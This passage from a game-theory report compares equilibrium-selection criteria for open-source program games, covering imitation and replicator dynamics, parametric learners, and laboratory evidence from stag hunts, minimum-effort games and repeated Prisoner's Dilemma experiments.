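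The earlier section on reading costs used e for the probability of mistaking a defector for a cooperator and f for the probability of failing to recognize a copy. For a favourable signal, p = 1 − f and q = e, so the long-run strategy cooperates after it if 2e + f < 1, which is also the condition for risk dominance when reading is free. With e = 0.4 and f = 0.3, two reading programs are still in equilibrium, because each earns 1.4 and a defector would earn only 1.2. But 2e + f is 1.1, so the long-run outcome is mutual defection.

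*Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2012) also gives an example in which a strategy can be an equilibrium without prevailing in the long run. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. A player never receives a warning signal about an opponent using the same strategy, but receives one with probability q if the opponent's strategy is different. Cooperating unless the signal appears is a strict equilibrium if q is above 1/5, but by Levine and Pesendorfer's formula it prevails in the long run only if q is above 1/3.

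Poor information can even make the long-run outcome worse than mutual defection. Levine and Pesendorfer show this with a game that adds a hostile action. Suppose that attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and the opponent's by 3, and that players see the signal "same" with probability 0.95 when the opponent is a copy and 0.6 when it uses a different strategy. Players who see "same" do nothing, because the signal is too weak to justify cooperating, but "different" is strong enough evidence that players who see it attack. Each copy then attacks other copies by mistake 5% of the time, so their average payoff is −0.2, compared with 0 if they did nothing.

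### Strategies that pass for others

Strategies may also differ in how easily others can identify them. Levine and Pesendorfer call a strategy informationally dominant if, whenever the population contains only that strategy and one rival, its players learn at least as much about which strategy an opponent uses as the rival's players do. Under some further conditions on the signals, a strategy that makes the best use of this information has positive long-run weight.

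A strategy can meet this condition without receiving any information, as long as its rivals receive none either. Levine and Pesendorfer add to the perfectly informed population a strategy that can masquerade as any other, so opponents cannot tell whether they face it. It also cannot identify its opponents. Every strategy that survives in the long run then takes the action that sacrifices the least of its own payoff, so cooperation disappears.

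CliqueBot is immune to this because it compares source code exactly, and any program with the same text also behaves the same way. Programs that judge an opponent by sampling its behaviour, such as TitForTatBot, are vulnerable.

### The eight-program table

In the eight-program library, DupocBot beats DefectBot, DBot, OBot, EBot and CupodBot. For example, if a share α of the population submits DupocBot and the rest submit EBot, DupocBot earns 2α + 3(1 − α) and EBot earns 2(1 − α) − α, so DupocBot is ahead by 1 + 2α. DupocBot ties with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot because all three cooperate with one another. If DupocBot found the two proofs that depend on the open question about proof lengths, it would also tie with EBot.

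Levine and Pesendorfer's theorem allows for ties, and taken literally it implies that only these three cooperative programs survive in the long run. But their proof assumes that the favoured program is displaced only if about half the population imitates blindly, and that assumption fails when programs tie.

1. In a population of DupocBots, someone innovates by submitting CooperateBot. Both programs earn 2, so players looking for the best program in use may pick either, and CooperateBot can take over without any blind imitation.
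2. Someone innovates by submitting DefectBot, which earns 3 against CooperateBot and takes over.
3. Someone innovates by submitting DupocBot, which earns 2 against its own copy while DefectBot earns nothing. DupocBot takes over again.

Each step needs just one innovation, so the population spends a positive share of its time in mutual defection. To calculate that share, we assume that the library contains only these three programs and that an innovator picks each with probability 1/3. In a large population, a CooperateBot innovation takes over from DupocBot about half the time, and the reverse takeover is equally likely. The takeovers in steps 2 and 3 always succeed. These rates balance when the population spends 60% of its time at DupocBot, 20% at CooperateBot and 20% at DefectBot.

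Adding CliqueBot to the eight programs blocks this route, because CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot and so CooperateBot cannot spread by drift. Displacing CliqueBot takes one innovation plus blind imitation by about half the population. Each of the other eight programs has at least one rival that can displace it after a single innovation, without blind imitation. CliqueBot therefore gets all the long-run weight, or shares it with other versions of itself if the library contains several.

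This reverses the result of the tracing procedure, which favored DupocBot because it does well against a variety of programs. Such variety is rare in the imitation model. The outcome there depends on whether a population can drift away from a program without anyone earning a lower payoff, which cannot happen at a strict equilibrium.

### Replicator dynamics

The imitation model describes what happens over the very long run. Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study a shorter horizon. In these dynamics, a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. There are no mutations, so a program that starts with no share never appears.

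All 1,000 starting populations, drawn at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

| Programs that survived | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

DupocBot's final share ranged from about 15% to 100%. The dynamics therefore support the payoff-dominant outcome but do not select a single program, and neither does payoff dominance.

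The result depends somewhat on the library. With seven programs, every population again reached full cooperation. With ten, including DupocTrollBot and a similar program aimed at CupodBot, 97.5% did, and most of the rest were still at full defection at the end of the longest simulations. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DupocBot, so DupocBot can become very rare while DupocTrollBot is common. The twelve-program library contains the same two hostile programs, but it also contains CIMCIC, which DupocTrollBot does not target, and every population reached full cooperation. In the eight-program library, the share reaching full cooperation would be 95.9% if DupocBot found the two disputed proofs.

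A population can remain near defection for so long because a rare DupocBot seldom meets its own kind. If its share is x and everyone else submits DefectBot, DupocBot earns 2x and the average payoff is 2x², so its share grows at the rate

x(2x − 2x²) = 2x²(1 − x).

The program takes about 50 units of time to reach half the population if it starts at 1%, and about 500,000 if it starts at one in a million.

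The starting population also matters if CliqueBot is available. In a population of only DupocBot and CliqueBot, whichever has more than half the places takes over, because each earns 2 against its own copy and 0 against the other. So DupocBot can avoid being replaced by CliqueBot over this horizon if it is common enough at the start.

### Why the mixtures can break down

The 955 populations that kept three programs are stable only in a limited sense. All three programs earn exactly 2, so no difference in payoff would reverse a change in their shares. In a finite population, the shares would drift as players came and went.

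The mixture resists exploitation as long as it contains enough DupocBot. Under the conditions from the earlier section on the library, 3c ≤ 2 keeps DefectBot out and 2c + 3t ≤ 2 keeps OBot out, where c and t are the shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. A population with c = 0.5 and t = 0.3 satisfies both, since 3c is 1.5 and 2c + 3t is 1.9. If TitForTatBot's share then drifts up to 0.35, replacing some of the DupocBot, 2c + 3t rises to 2.05 and a newly arrived OBot earns more than every other program.

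Cooperation would probably recover, since all 1,000 simulated starting populations reached it, including many with plenty of exploiters. But the population would go through a period of exploitation each time. DupocBot on its own is safer because no program can earn more than 2 against it, though CooperateBot can still drift in. Only a strict equilibrium, such as a pair of CliqueBots, rules out drift.

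### The secret handshake

In 1990, Arthur Robson described how a "secret handshake" could start cooperation in a population of defectors. A mutant sends a signal that nobody else uses. It cooperates with anyone who returns the signal and otherwise behaves like the rest of the population. The mutants lose nothing against the old population and do better against each other, so they spread. CliqueBot works this way, with its own text as the signal.

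Once most players in the Prisoner's Dilemma use Robson's handshake, another mutant can send the signal and then defect. This mutant earns more than the cooperators, and the population eventually returns to defection. CliqueBot avoids this problem because a player can return its signal only by submitting the same program. If a program checked only for a password in the first line of the other file, a defector could exploit it by copying that line. If reading the other program lowered a player's payoff, CliqueBot would also struggle to spread at first, because it would earn less than DefectBot until enough copies of CliqueBot were present.

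### Learning by small adjustments

Populations change by replacing one program with another, but a neural network usually learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models two such learners that can read each other's parameters.

In their basic model, each player has one parameter θ between −5 and 5. A player cooperates with probability

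σ(own θ + γ × other player's θ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter, and γ = 0 means that neither reads the other. Each player repeatedly adjusts their own θ in the direction that raises their own payoff, a method called gradient ascent.

When both parameters are close to 0, a small increase in a player's θ raises their own probability of cooperating by some amount x and the other player's by γx. With this report's payoffs, the player loses x and gains 3γx. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3. For a general symmetric game, with the payoffs R, P, T and S defined in the section on reading costs, Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold

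γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

The formula applies when the denominator is positive. For the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, it gives 3/7. In tests of 100 values of γ, each from 20 random starting points, learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value.

The threshold shows only which direction learning takes at first, and learning can end at a point that is not an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, learners in Todorov and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma can move to the cooperative corner, where both parameters are 5, although a player could do better by jumping to a distant parameter value. The same happens with this report's payoffs. Both players earn about 2 in that corner, but one who jumped to a θ of about −4.3 would earn 2.33, cooperating with probability 0.31 while the other still cooperated with probability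 0.88. With γ = 1.5, the corner passed Todorov and colleagues' equilibrium test.

In another version, the players learned the coupling itself, using a small neural network. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs. Players that started with no sensitivity to either parameter did not reliably find cooperation, although the network could represent it. Players that learn by small adjustments can therefore maintain conditional cooperation more easily than they can develop it from scratch.

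### A single choice made once

All these processes depend on a history of play. A player who submits a program only once, against a stranger, cannot copy players who did well earlier or correct a mistake in a later round.

Long-run shares are also a poor guide to the opponents in a first encounter. OBot and DefectBot died out in every simulation of the eight-program library because other programs earned more over many rounds, but a first-time entrant may still submit them. Although the replicator dynamics favor neither DupocBot nor CooperateBot once the exploiters have gone, a player facing an unknown opponent has a clear reason to prefer DupocBot, because it earns 0 against DefectBot and CooperateBot earns −1.

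With n versions of CliqueBot, the dynamics predict that an established population will have settled on one of them. A player who can observe that population should submit the same version, but one who can't still has only a one in n chance of matching.

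## Checking the choice against how people play coordination games

Economists have tested payoff dominance and risk dominance on paid volunteers since the late 1980s, mostly with stag hunts. The volunteers choose actions instead of programs, but their choices show how closely people follow the criteria when they can see the payoffs. In a typical experiment, the two actions have neutral labels such as "1" and "2", and players have a new partner each round.

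### Eight earlier experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled the data from eight stag hunt experiments published between 1992 and 2012, with 970 players and 18 combinations of payoffs. They compared the games by the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability with which the other player can hunt hare while stag is still a best reply. In the stag hunt from the first section, stag is a best reply only if the other player hunts stag with a probability of at least 3/4, so the basin is 1/4. Stag is risk-dominant if its basin is larger than 1/2, so risk dominance does not distinguish a basin of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

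Payoff dominance predicts that everyone hunts stag in all 18 cases, but in two of them nobody did by the eighth round. Risk dominance predicted play better. Stag was risk-dominant in only two cases, and by the eighth round 96% of players chose it in one and 100% in the other. But when stag's basin of attraction was one half or smaller, the share hunting stag ranged from 0% to 90%, and some groups reached 100%. People can therefore settle on stag even when it is not risk-dominant.

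The basin predicted experienced players' behavior better than risk dominance did. When Dal Bó and colleagues included both variables in one statistical model, the basin had a strong effect in the eighth round, and risk dominance had no clear effect beyond it. In the first round, risk dominance had a clear effect and the basin did not. First-round play is more like submitting a program once, but the first-round result relies on only two cases in which stag was risk-dominant. Also, 72% of the cases had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, which left little variation to study.

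### Sixteen games on one screen

To get more variation, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with 70 students at Brown University. In each of 15 rounds, a student played 16 stag hunts at once against one partner, then moved on to a new one. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each. Only the payoffs for mismatches varied. One randomly chosen game from one round determined a student's pay, at $35 per 100 points.

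The table shows the percentage of students who hunted stag in the last round, with the basin in brackets.

| Lone hare hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| 65 | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| 45 | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
| 25 | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

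A majority chose stag in 7 of the 16 games, down from 11 in the first round. Risk dominance correctly predicts the majority choice in 14 games. It fails in the game with a basin of 0.53, where stag is risk-dominant but only 40% chose it, and in the game with a basin of 0.20, where the students split evenly.

Groups differed widely around these averages. In the game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of one group came to hunt stag and less than 20% of another. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. A larger basin raised the share of stag hunters steeply when the basin was above one half, but made little difference below that.

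Risk aversion does not explain these results. Another 70 students played the same games for lottery tickets, so that each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $35. A player who wants the best chance at the prize then has no reason to accept fewer points on average in exchange for less risk. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from those of the first group in any of the 16 games.

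Other students played just one of the games for 15 rounds, and they hunted stag far more often than those who saw all 16. In the game with a basin of 0.38, where stag had fallen to 20%, it rose to a high level when students played only that game. Expanding the game to five actions hardly changed the result, so the number of options probably doesn't explain the difference. The other games on the screen may be part of the reason, because in the first round students were more likely to hunt stag in a game if its neighbours on the screen had large basins.

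### Raising the stakes

Both risk dominance and the basin depend only on the ratio between the deviation losses, so multiplying every payoff by ten changes neither. In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether the size of the losses matters when the ratio stays the same. Their 192 players played in groups of eight for 75 rounds. In all three games, two stag hunters got 45 each, a lone stag hunter got 0, and the basin was 1/5.

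| Lone hare hunter | Two hare hunters | Deviation losses | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 each | 3 and 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 each | 5 and 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 each | 10 and 40 | 53% | 31% |

The percentages are from Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data, and the first row also includes players from a 2012 experiment with an equivalent game. Larger losses led to less stag hunting, although the criteria treat the three games as identical. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) add that groups also settled down faster when the losses were larger. This makes sense if players learn from their mistakes, since a mistake is easier to notice when it leads to a larger loss.

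The size of the losses may also explain the even split in the 16-game experiment. The game with a basin of 0.20 had deviation losses of 5 and 20 points, the smallest total in the table, and more players chose stag in it than in any of the five games with basins from 0.33 to 0.53.

### Learning a principle from similar games

Most of these experiments repeated one game many times. In a 2000 study, Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio instead gave groups of eight a sequence of 75 similar stag hunts. With payoffs rescaled, two stag hunters got 1 each, a lone stag hunter got 0, and a hare hunter got x whatever the other player did. The value of x varied randomly between 0 and 1 from round to round. The experimenters also scrambled the positions of the two actions, so players could not simply press the same button again.

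Stag is risk-dominant in this game when x is below ½. Devetag and Ortmann report the following rates.

| | x below ½ | x above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Stag in the first 10 rounds | 85% | 65% |
| Stag in the last 10 rounds | almost 100% | about 90% |

Here payoff dominance predicted behavior well, even when it conflicted with risk dominance. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that scrambling the game pushed players to look for a general rule, and "hunt stag" satisfied both criteria in about half the rounds. The players also knew they would stay with the same seven people throughout, which may have helped them build trust.

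Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, replicated the result. Every group that settled on a convention settled on the efficient one. The project began when Van Huyck bet five dollars that groups who had learned to hunt stag would carry the habit over to a harder game, in which eight people do well only if all of them choose a high number. Two such groups tried it, and both soon fell to the lowest number. In a later experiment with more forgiving games, players who had first played stag hunts chose higher numbers than players who had not. These games had seven options instead of two and a different payoff structure, so the players seem to have learned a principle rather than a particular move.

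### Larger groups, and effort that costs nothing

The harder game comes from a 1990 study by Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × the lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort.

If everyone chooses 7, everyone earns $1.30. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10, and a player who chooses 1 always earns $0.70. Every level from 1 to 7 is a strict equilibrium if all players choose it, and payoff dominance selects 7.

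Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that first choices varied widely in groups of 14 to 16, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. According to Devetag and Ortmann, pairs who played together repeatedly coordinated on the efficient outcome, while pairs that changed every round did not.

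A simple calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose the others choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if all of them choose 7 and loses $0.60 otherwise, so 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that they all choose 7 is above one half. A single partner therefore has to choose 7 with a probability above 50%, while each of 14 independent partners has to do so with a probability above 95%.

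Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination*, avoided this problem by starting with small groups and adding members slowly. The groups maintained high effort as they grew if the newcomers knew the group's history.

The treatment most relevant to programs removed the cost of effort. Choosing 7 then never earned a player less than any other choice, and it earned more if everyone else chose 7 too. Although play in these groups had just collapsed towards the lowest effort, 84% of players chose 7 in the first round and 96% did by the fifth. When the experimenters restored the cost, play collapsed again, with 84% of players choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

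### Options that nobody should choose

The tracing procedure starts from a prior over all the other player's actions, including those a rational player would avoid. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, tested whether such actions affect how people play. They added a third, cooperative action to a stag hunt. In several of their games, two cooperating players would earn more than in either equilibrium, but the cooperative action was dominated, so a selfish player should never choose it.

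Devetag and Ortmann report that few players chose the dominated action. But *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, a working paper by Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), states that changing the payoffs connected with a dominated action could change which equilibrium the players reached. The players did not always reach the efficient equilibrium.

This can happen in an invented version of the stag hunt from the first section, which adds a third action, "help", and has the following payoffs for the row player.

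| | Stag | Hare | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 0 or 10 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Help | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Hunting hare always earns more than helping. Suppose a player starts with a uniform prior over the three actions. Hare has an expected payoff of 4. Stag has an expected payoff of 4/3 if it earns 0 against a helper and 14/3 if it earns 10. The tracing procedure therefore leads to hare in the first case and stag in the second, even though nobody helps in either.

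Ross and colleagues found their results consistent with a modified tracing procedure, in which players initially believe the opponent might be a cooperative type who chooses the dominated action. These results are some of the most direct laboratory support for tracing, as opposed to criteria that depend only on the equilibria.

The same belief could matter in a program game, where a player who expects many naive opponents might give CooperateBot a high probability. Under that prior, DefectBot can start with a higher expected payoff than DupocBot.

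### Promises before play

A 1992 experiment, run by the same team as the three-action games, tested the effect of letting players send messages. Two players who chose the efficient action got 1,000 points each, a player who chose it alone got 0, and a player who chose the safe action always got 800. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the second half of the experiment, 0% of pairs reached the efficient outcome without messages, 53% did when one player could announce a choice, and 90% did when both could.

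That game does not test Aumann's argument that a promise to play the efficient action is worthless, because a player who takes the safe 800 gains nothing by misleading the other. Charness therefore ran an experiment in Barcelona with games in which such a player can gain by misleading the other. One was Aumann's example with the payoffs multiplied by ten. In each pair, one player could mark a slip of paper to say which action they intended to play. In a separate treatment, the sender chose an action before writing the message. A third group played a Prisoner's Dilemma, to check whether people feel bound by what they have written.

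| Treatment | Players | Messages announcing the efficient action | Both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 84 | none | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 66 | 95% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 36 | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message then choice | 18 | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, players believed it and were usually right to. The riskiness of the efficient action hardly mattered. Charness used three versions of the game, in which the efficient action was worthwhile only if the other player would choose it with probability above 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 84%, 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, senders kept only about one promise in ten, so a written promise alone does not make people keep their word.

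Messages had less effect when players chose their actions before writing them. Of the six groups in this treatment, two played the efficient action almost throughout, two soon abandoned it, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. A cautious test that counted each group once found no statistically significant difference from play without messages. Only this treatment supports Aumann, though Devetag and Ortmann list Charness's experiment as evidence for him.

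Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found stronger support for Aumann when both players sent messages by computer. Charness reports that, in their experiment, players who had both announced the efficient action chose it 96% of the time in the game where the safe action always paid 800, but only 50% of the time in a game where a player who intended to play safe would gain by misleading the other. When Charness repeated the second game with a written message from one player, the efficient outcome occurred 84% of the time. He could not say whether the difference came from the number of messages, the paper slips or the choice of students.

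Aumann was thus right about which promises people have reason to doubt, but people doubt them much less often than his argument implies. Players of a program game may be at the disadvantage of someone who chooses before talking, because a company that opens talks about a joint standard has often already written its program. That disadvantage should matter less for an agreement on DupocBot, which resembles the game with the safe 800.

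### Stag hunts that match program games

The comparisons in the rest of this section are original except where a source is cited. Some of these experiments fit program games exactly. For example, the choice between CliqueBot and DefectBot with a reading cost of c can be rescaled into the game that Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio used, with x equal to c/2. Adding c to every payoff and then dividing by 2 leaves the best replies and the basin unchanged. After this rescaling, two CliqueBots earn 1 each, a CliqueBot that meets DefectBot earns 0, and DefectBot always earns c/2. The basin of CliqueBot is therefore 1 − c/2.

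Five of the payoff combinations in Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data also have this form. The next table translates them into reading costs.

| Equivalent reading cost | Basin | Players | Efficient action in round 1 | Efficient action in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 1.38 | 0.31 | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 1.50 | 0.25 | 110 | 60% | 56% |
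| 1.60 | 0.20 | 80 | 41% | 13% |

People shifted away from the efficient action at a cost between the limits set by risk dominance (a cost of 1) and payoff dominance (a cost of 2). In the first round, most still chose the efficient action at a cost of 1.5, where a rule based on risk dominance alone selects DefectBot, but only a minority did at 1.6. Groups again varied widely around the averages. At a cost of 1.5, the share choosing the efficient action ranged from 0% to 100% across groups by the eighth round.

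The first-round figures are more relevant to someone who submits a single program to a stranger. Even these may be too high if the players expected to meet each other again. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton that Devetag and Ortmann describe, 60% of players chose the risky action in the first round when they knew they would keep the same partner, but only 30% did when their partners would change.

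All five costs in the table are large compared with the 2 points that mutual cooperation is worth. For smaller costs, the best evidence is the sequence of 75 stag hunts, where x was sometimes close to 0. When x was below ½, which corresponds to a cost below 1, players already chose the efficient action 85% of the time in the early rounds.

### When trying to cooperate costs nothing

If reading is free, DupocBot's basin against DefectBot is 1, whereas the largest basin in either of Dal Bó and colleagues' data sets is about 0.76. In the closest laboratory case, the treatment where effort cost nothing, 84% chose the efficient action immediately. This suggests that most people would submit DupocBot in this case.

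One reason for caution is that people do not always choose an option that both criteria favor. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-by-two game in which only half the players chose the action that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

The other reason is that the laboratory players saw their payoffs in a table, while a player in a program game has to work them out. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked wrongly expected two DupocBots to defect against each other. Someone who believes this expects DupocBot to earn 0 against its own copy, the same as DefectBot, and sees no reason to prefer it. The high rates with costless effort are therefore evidence about people who have seen the payoff table for the programs, and are probably too high for people who have seen only the code.

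### Ties as matching problems

None of the stag hunts helps with a choice between two versions of CliqueBot, because that is a pure matching game, in which the players only need to pick the same one.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil included a similar treatment in another study. Groups of nine chose numbers from 1 to 7, and each player's payoff depended only on the distance between their own number and the group's median. All seven equilibria paid the same. Crawford notes that the players appeared to use the numbers themselves to coordinate, which a theory that ignores labels does not allow. Their task was easier than choosing a CliqueBot, however, because a player one step away from the median lost only a little, while two CliqueBots that differ by a single space earn nothing.

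People may also overlook an equilibrium that avoids a tie between two others. *Bounded best response and collective optimality reasoning* (2017) studied games with three equilibria, two of which were interchangeable. The third was the best plan for the pair, because players who cannot tell the other two apart may fail to match. Players were more likely to choose the third if it divided the payoffs more equally than the other two, and less likely if both players would have earned more by matching on either of the others.

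A program game can easily have this structure. Suppose the library contains two versions of CliqueBot and a third program that cooperates with its own copy three quarters of the time and defects against everything else. Two copies of the third program earn 3 × ¾ − ¾ = 1.5 each, while two players who pick at random between the versions of CliqueBot earn only 1 each on average. The third program is therefore the better plan for players who cannot communicate, but it earns less than either version of CliqueBot does when both players choose the same program. People tended to pass over the best plan under this condition. The 1988 theory also rejects the third program, because each CliqueBot equilibrium payoff-dominates it, and this leaves a tie between the two versions.

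## Checking the choice against strategies that people and language models write

In a stag hunt a player picks one action, while a program is a complete plan for responding to any opponent. Laboratory players come closer to choosing a plan in the indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same two people play round after round and a random draw after each round determines whether the match continues. Each player needs a strategy, a rule for responding to what has happened so far. Some evidence also comes from program games themselves, including a 2013 tournament and experiments in which language models write the programs. The calculations with the payoffs from the first section are original to this report.

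### Risk dominance in a repeated game

If a match is likely enough to continue, both cooperation and defection are equilibria. The product rule compares two strategies, but a repeated game has infinitely many. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a selection criterion from axioms. Their criterion requires a higher probability of continuing than cooperation needs to be an equilibrium.

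Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, obtain the threshold by comparing only two strategies, Always Defect and Grim. Grim, the grim trigger from the section on reading costs, defects forever once the other player has defected. They call cooperation risk-dominant if Grim is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy.

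Let δ be the probability that the match continues after each round, and take the payoffs from the first section.

1. Two Grim players earn 2 in every round. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so each expects 2/(1 − δ).
2. Always Defect earns 3 against Grim in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who leaves the Grim equilibrium therefore loses 2/(1 − δ) − 3.
3. Grim earns -1 against Always Defect in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who leaves the Always Defect equilibrium therefore loses 1.
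4. Grim is an equilibrium if the loss in step 2 is at least 0, which requires δ ≥ 1/3. It is risk-dominant if that loss is larger than 1, which requires δ > 1/2.

At δ = 3/4, two Grim players expect 8 each, and the deviation losses are 5 and 1. A player should choose Grim if the probability that the other player chooses it is above 1/6. At δ = 0.4, the losses are 1/3 and 1, so Grim is still an equilibrium, but a player should choose it only if that probability is above 3/4.

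These figures stay the same if Tit for Tat replaces Grim. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so, like Grim, it loses the first round to Always Defect and defects after that.

The choice of pair matters more when players sometimes carry out the wrong action by accident. In one experiment with such errors, the risk dominance of Tit for Tat did not explain how much people cooperated. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data using Payback, a similar strategy that, unlike Tit for Tat, can be part of an equilibrium in that game. They found that the risk dominance of Payback did explain how much people cooperated. An analyst who can choose the cooperative strategy after seeing the data has some freedom to make risk dominance fit.

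### How well the threshold predicts cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 matches each, with a randomly chosen partner every time. A player got 50 points for defecting alone, 12 for cooperating alone and 25 for mutual defection. The experimenters varied the points for mutual cooperation and the probability that a match continued after each round. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round of a match. As in the stag hunts, the basin is the highest probability of meeting a defector at which cooperating is still a best reply.

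| Probability of continuing | Points for mutual cooperation | Basin of Grim | First match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.19 | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.28 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.62 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.73 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.84 | 57% | 85% |

Over all matches, players cooperated more often in each of the three games where cooperation was risk-dominant than in any other game. But in the game with a basin of 0.62, most players defected even though cooperation was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Cooperation also fell between the first and last match in three of the nine sessions where it was risk-dominant.

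In the first match, however, players cooperated more often in the game with a basin of 0.28 than in the one with a basin of 0.73, so the criterion describes how people play with experience better than how they play at first.

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Some of the games lasted a single round.

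| First-round cooperation | Not risk-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| First match | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh match | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 63% |

Most of the gap arises because players learn to defect when cooperation is not risk-dominant. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, experienced players cooperated about as rarely as people do in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoff dominance alone therefore predicts play in these games poorly.

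Cooperation rates still vary a great deal among games in which cooperation is risk-dominant. Two such games had the same 7/8 probability of continuing, but the loss from cooperating with a defector was much larger in one than in the other. The basin of attraction for cooperation was about 0.95 in the game with the small loss and 0.65 in the game with the large loss. By the seventh match, 86% cooperated in the first and at most 35% in the second. By the fifteenth match, a larger basin clearly raised cooperation only where cooperation was already risk-dominant, which is the pattern Dal Bó and colleagues found in stag hunts.

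The threshold may work for a reason other than risk dominance. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that above the threshold of Blonski and colleagues there is an equilibrium that survives imperfect observation and small changes in payoffs. Its strategy, Semi-Grim, cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and otherwise randomizes. If people played Semi-Grim, the evidence would support robustness to noise as much as risk dominance. Experiments that ask people for their strategies can help settle this.

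### What changes when players can read the code

A Grim player discovers a defector by losing a round to it, whereas DupocBot reads the defector's code before playing and loses nothing. A player who is the only one to leave the defecting equilibrium therefore loses 1 in the repeated game and 0 in the program game.

The repeated game matches a program game in which reading is unreliable. Multiplying every payoff by 1 − δ leaves the best replies unchanged and gives the following table for the row player.

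| | Grim | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | −(1 − δ) |
| Always Defect | 3(1 − δ) | 0 |

With e = 1 − δ, this is the table for a program that mistakes DefectBot for a cooperator with probability e, as in the section on reading costs. Players in a match with a 90% chance of continuing therefore face the same choice as players whose cooperative program makes that mistake 10% of the time.

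The repeated game is a useful supplement to the stag hunts because its players see only the payoffs of a single round and must work out what a strategy will earn, as someone writing a program must.

In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette also fitted a statistical model to the pooled data and used it to predict cooperation in an older experiment whose payoffs have the same proportions as those in the first section.

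| Probability of continuing | Equivalent error rate | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.895 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 0.105 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the middle row, where neither strategy risk-dominates the other, experienced players split about evenly between the two. In the last row, cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the other will cooperate with a probability above 6%, yet the model predicts that nearly four in ten players would defect in their first match. Someone who submits one program to a stranger is in the same position as these first-time players.

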